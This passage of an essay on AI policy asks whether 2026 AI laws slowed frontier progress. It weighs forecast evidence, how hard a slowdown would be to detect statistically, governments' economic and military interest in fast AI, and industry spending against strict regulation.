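Frontier AI has no equivalent of the comparison researchers could make for medicines between the United States and Britain, which had similar companies and looser rules. All the leading American developers sell in California and Europe, so they became subject to the same laws at about the same time. Chinese developers have different rules, but they also have fewer chips, and they learn from American models, so regulation that slowed the Americans would probably slow them too.

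Forecasts made before the laws took effect are another possible baseline. In *AI wasn't overhyped*, Benjamin Todd (2026) checked 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everybody had expected too little progress. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September. This makes a large slowdown unlikely, though the laws may still have slowed AI if the forecasters underestimated how fast it would advance without regulation.

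A small slowdown would be very hard to detect. Suppose an index of AI capability normally rises by 15 points a year. A dozen leading models come out each year, and each typically scores about 2 points above or below the trend. If a law cut growth by a tenth, the index would rise by 13.5 points a year. After one year, the typical error in the estimated growth rate would be about 2 points, more than the 1.5 points lost. After two years, the error would shrink to about 0.7 points, and the slowdown would begin to show. But by then companies would have bought more chips and found better methods, so nobody could be sure which change had altered the trend.

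Rules and progress can also have a common cause. Amodei asked for stricter laws because of Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, which were also a sign that AI was advancing quickly. Someone who only compared dates might conclude that regulation speeds AI up, even if it doesn't.

The evidence rules out a dramatic slowdown but not a modest one. The content of the laws is a better guide to their effect than the trends are. For example, a rule that requires a company to publish a document is unlikely to delay a model by months.

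### Do governments want AI to slow down?

The laws may do little to slow AI because many governments want it to advance quickly, most obviously for economic growth. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only 4 percent of the economy. He added that other investment would probably have replaced some of it. Even so, few presidents would willingly stop the fastest-growing part of the economy. On the day of the accord, Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres despite local objections, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

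Investors give politicians a similar reason for caution. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the November elections, and Smith links the fall to the change in Congress. Other news may have contributed, but a government planning a real slowdown would have to expect a reaction at least as large.

European leaders worry that they are too far behind in AI. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced plans for seven large AI computing centres costing about €30 billion. The Commission is now helping to pay for faster AI development while also enforcing the rules on AI.

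Governments also want AI for their armed forces. In his introduction to the AI Action Plan, which Chiang reproduces, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the department punished it by labelling it a supply-chain risk, a step intended for suppliers that might let a foreign enemy into military systems. Anthropic sued.

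The White House's new AI task force supervises the accord, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration also meant it to prevent excessive regulation (Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026)). Even politicians who want binding rules rarely argue for falling behind. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in a statement that also said America "must lead the way in AI innovation" (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026)).

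### The money in politics

Companies and investors have spent heavily to keep AI regulation light. Leading the Future, a political fund whose main donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set aside another $65 million for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards.

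Although these sums are large for politics, they are tiny for the industry. If an AI company is worth $1.5 trillion and its investors want 10 percent a year, a rule that postponed all its profits by one year would cost them about $136 billion. That is more than 700 times what Leading the Future and Meta had put up together. A company could rationally spend as much as those two combined even if it had only a slight chance of preventing such a rule.

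The effect of lobbying money on laws is harder to show. New York removed its audit requirement and cut its fines after industry lobbying, although the governor may have wanted a law closer to California's anyway. Illinois kept its audit requirement despite what the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls a "fierce tech lobby," which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join.
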